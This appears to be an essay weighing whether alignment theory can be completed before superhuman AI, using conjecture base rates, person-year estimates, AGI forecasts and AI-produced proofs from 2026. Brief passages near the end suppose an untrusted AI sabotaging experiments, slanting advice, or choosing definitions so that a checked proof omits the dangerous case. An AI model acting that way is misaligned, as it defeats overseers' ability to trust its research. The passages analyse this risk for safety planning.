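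Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated a base rate for how long mathematical conjectures take to resolve. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted when people had posed and resolved them, and in 2020 it updated the list. Many were still open, so averaging only the solved ones would have underestimated the time needed. AI Impacts instead used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each age, the method takes the conjectures that stayed open at least that long and finds the share resolved at that age. Multiplying the shares that stayed open at each age up to a given time gives the chance that a conjecture stays open past that time.

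The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. The chance that mathematicians resolve a conjecture within t years is then

P = 1 − 2^(−t/117)

This gives a chance of about 1% over 2 years, 6% over 10 years and 11% over 20 years. On such a curve, a conjecture that has been open for 80 years is no closer to a solution than a new one.

The sample is biased in both directions. People may remember an old conjecture only because someone solved it, which makes the estimated half-life too short. Hard conjectures also become famous because they are hard, which makes the estimate too long. The second bias may explain why Christiano could believe that clean algorithmic problems usually either have a solution within 10 years or are provably impossible, since most of the problems that were resolved quickly never became well known.

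Bergal suggests applying the result to AI only as far as open problems in AI theory resemble mathematical ones. The main difference is that the 117 years start when a conjecture is stated, and much of agent foundations doesn't have stated conjectures yet. Wentworth, for example, is still asking what format high-level information naturally takes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, but Winer writes in his overview for ARC that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. The time needed to find the right statement has to be added to the time needed to prove it. An alignment theory also needs several results, and a disproof would resolve a conjecture without providing any protection.

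Because of these differences, the historical rate overstates alignment theory's chance of success. On the other hand, alignment theorists can change their target. If a conjecture is too hard, ARC can replace it with an easier one that would still help, which someone trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis can't do.

### Counting the work in person-years

Christopher Olah of Anthropic, one of Open Philanthropy's advisors in 2016, once drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. (P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) In early 2026 another researcher tried to put numbers on the scale, mostly by asking language models for rough estimates:

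| Project | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

The researcher guessed that alignment was 10–20% done. If the roughly 10,000 person-years in the middle of the last row's range are 10–20% of the job, the whole job would take 50,000–100,000 person-years, several times as much as steam engine safety and far less than Apollo. The full range gives 18,000–270,000. The researcher concluded that the field was very likely not on track to finish before superintelligence, and wanted it to grow more than twice as fast.

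One commenter objected that a person-year in the 2020s achieves more than one in the 1800s, because researchers have better tools and share results faster. The researcher replied that the 10% guess already allowed for this, because it was based mostly on the last five years of progress. That is a fair answer, but the guess is the weakest number in the calculation. If alignment is 2% done, the same 10,000 person-years imply a total of 500,000.

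We can learn little about theory from these totals. The researcher expected alignment to be mostly painstaking work like air safety, where people keep adding precautions and fixing faults until the system is safe enough. In that kind of work, more effort reliably produces more progress. P versus NP has received less effort than steam engine safety and is still unsolved, because few people can contribute and nobody knows which new idea it needs. Agent foundations has the same difficulty. ARC's project had used only about three person-years by October 2023, so almost none of the 10,000 went into it.

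### Steps that have to come in order

Hiring more people helps less when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a theory needs S years of steps that must follow one another, and another P person-years that researchers can share out. With n researchers it takes roughly

S + P/n years

As an example with invented values, if theory needs 12 years of work that must be done in sequence (S) and 188 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people (P), ten researchers would need about 31 years and a hundred would need about 14. Adding more researchers could never bring the total below 12 years, because the sequential work can't be divided.

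Winer calls ARC's search for estimators for new architectures "extremely parallelizable". The work on real-world data still requires too much background to give to outsiders, although Winer thinks ARC could separate out pieces for them with some effort. Deciding what to align an AI to requires first knowing how ARC's methods would work, and he expects that nobody will be able to test ideas about that decision for years. If he is right, the last steps of ARC's plan may come too late even if many more people join now.

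AI can shorten the sequence of research steps by doing each step faster, which extra staff can't do. But Christiano expects even very competent AI systems to have trouble dividing up research when little calendar time is left.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of when that time will run out. It defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the broadly superhuman AI in Christiano's deadline. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records the years by which two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave AGI a 50% chance:

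| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the automated coder, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 by August. Lifland's was still January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

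The largest change came three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

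Their main evidence was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters worked out that the effect of AI alone was to make progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

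Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the forecasters' interpretation of them. Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Surveys of its staff suggested very large gains from AI, but a sevenfold gain would imply that the company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. A survey at OpenAI asked what researchers would trade for such models, and Tadepalli calculates that the answers imply a gain of only about 1.3 times.

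Tadepalli's other objection, which matters more for alignment theory, is that METR's evidence concerns AI that does AI research, and going from there to AI that surpasses experts in every field may require data that companies can collect only slowly. In that case, AI could do most research for some years before it becomes broadly superhuman, and those years would probably be alignment theory's best opportunity.

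*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a much later forecast. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert gave a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 roughly 20%. AI could make human theorists obsolete before the panel recognises AGI, because the institute's definition also requires AI to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and panels take time to agree.

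The panel answered before METR's report. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, more than seven months before the end of that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that experts had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had predicted even slower progress. This is a good reason to move the panel's 2050 forecast much earlier, but it doesn't establish 2027.

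### The proofs of autumn 2026

Seven weeks in autumn made the base rate for conjectures look out of date:

| Problem | Open since | Date of AI proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 6 October 2026 |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 2009 | early November |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November |
| VP ≠ VNP | late 1970s | 23 November |
| Exact exponent of matrix multiplication | late 1960s | 24 November |

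With a half-life of 117 years, a list of 100 famous conjectures should lose one about every 20 months.

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, approximations even slightly better than those from standard methods are too hard to compute efficiently. OpenAI released the proof in a batch of 372 results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for years. She described the new code in the paper as "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

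VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on the same day that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Anthropic showed that a circuit of additions and multiplications needs at least about exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) steps to compute the permanent of an n × n grid, for some constant c > 0. That eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

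The matrix multiplication result surprised Aaronson even more. In October OpenAI had found a method that multiplies n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He had been sceptical, but was still surprised that the exponent is a simple fraction.

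The apparent proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears directly on ARC because the estimator in Winer's prime factor example relied on a consequence of the hypothesis. The heuristic argument was therefore right long before anyone could prove it, which supports ARC's bet that computational phenomena have good explanations. The proof's length suggests those explanations may be hard to find. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it ran to 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. But ARC needs only heuristic arguments, which can be far shorter than proofs.

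### Which parts of theory speed up

The problems solved in autumn all had exact statements, so research that theorists can state just as precisely should now go much faster. This includes much of ARC's current work, because anyone can check whether an estimator for a given kind of network beats sampling with the same amount of compute. Kosoy's agenda should also benefit, since it depends on proving regret bounds. Wentworth's should benefit less until he can say precisely what he is looking for.

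Mathematicians also have to decide what to prove, and an article in Physics World argues that posing problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them. It adds that solutions sometimes require new tools, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. AI can evidently invent such tools, because the Unique Games proof depends on a code that nobody had seen before. A proof checker could confirm that the code worked, but nobody has a similar check for whether a definition of "agent" or "good explanation" captures what matters for safety.

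ARC, for example, lacks a definition of "mechanistic". An AI told only to beat sampling might derive a very complicated object from a network's weights, run it on 100 samples and report the average. Winer's rule about unseen behaviour forbids this, but a proof checker can't enforce the rule because it is written in ordinary language. An automated search could therefore produce many estimators that beat sampling on accuracy but are useless for catching deception.

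AI can make choosing definitions somewhat faster. Researchers often spend months working out what a definition implies before they find that it fails. If an AI can find a counterexample overnight, they can try many more definitions in a year. Moshkovitz similarly imagined a mathematical world that would be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, where AI could check and implement those ideas.

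Christiano was more cautious in the summer, before these proofs. He warned that conceptual research by AI might remain "slop" that developers have optimised for short-term performance, in which case human attention would limit progress even more. The autumn results don't refute this, because training can reward a correct proof much more reliably than a wise choice of definition, but they make his plan to automate ARC's technical work look more realistic. ARC's researchers already used AI extensively, and Christiano wanted to hire an engineer to build better tools, obtain access to models and computing power, and automate the work as fast as possible.

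Theory also has an advantage over other alignment research that AI might do, because people can accept a computer-checked proof from an AI they don't trust. Such an AI could sabotage an experiment or slant its advice. But the check covers only the theorem, so an AI that also chose the definitions could prove something true that leaves out the dangerous case.

If agent-foundations researchers are right about what is missing, faster proofs would help them least. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested 50 years for a better approach. Even a fivefold speed-up would still leave 10, and it could begin only once someone had found that approach. If most of the remaining work is of this kind, MIRI's decision to prioritize halting frontier development over its own research makes sense.

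### Whether a fivefold speed-up is enough

Suppose a theory needs 20 more years of work at the old pace, AI makes research five times faster, and broadly superhuman AI arrives in either 2 or 6 years. All of these numbers are invented:

| Case | Calculation | Years needed | Done in 2 years? | Done in 6 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the work goes 5 times faster | 20/5 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 5 of the 20 years go into definitions, which don't speed up | 15/5 + 5 | 8 | No | No |
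| The same, but definitions go twice as fast | 15/5 + 5/2 | 5.5 | No | Yes |

With the six-year deadline, the theory is finished in time only if no more than 2.5 of the original 20 years are work that AI can't speed up. With the two-year deadline, all of the work would have to go ten times faster.

The example also overstates theory's chances, because AI speeds up AI development as well. If progress towards superhuman AI goes 1.7 times faster, a deadline that was 6 years away at the old pace is only about 3.5 years away, and even the theory that needs 4 years would finish too late. For theory to finish in time in this example, AI would have to speed it up at least 3.3 times as much as it speeds up AI development.

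A deliberate slowdown would change that ratio if theorists could keep using existing models. If those models made theorists five times faster, they would get as much done in each year of delay as in five years at the old pace. Because AI has become better at mathematics, a slowdown would therefore help alignment theory more now than when MIRI turned to policy in 2024.
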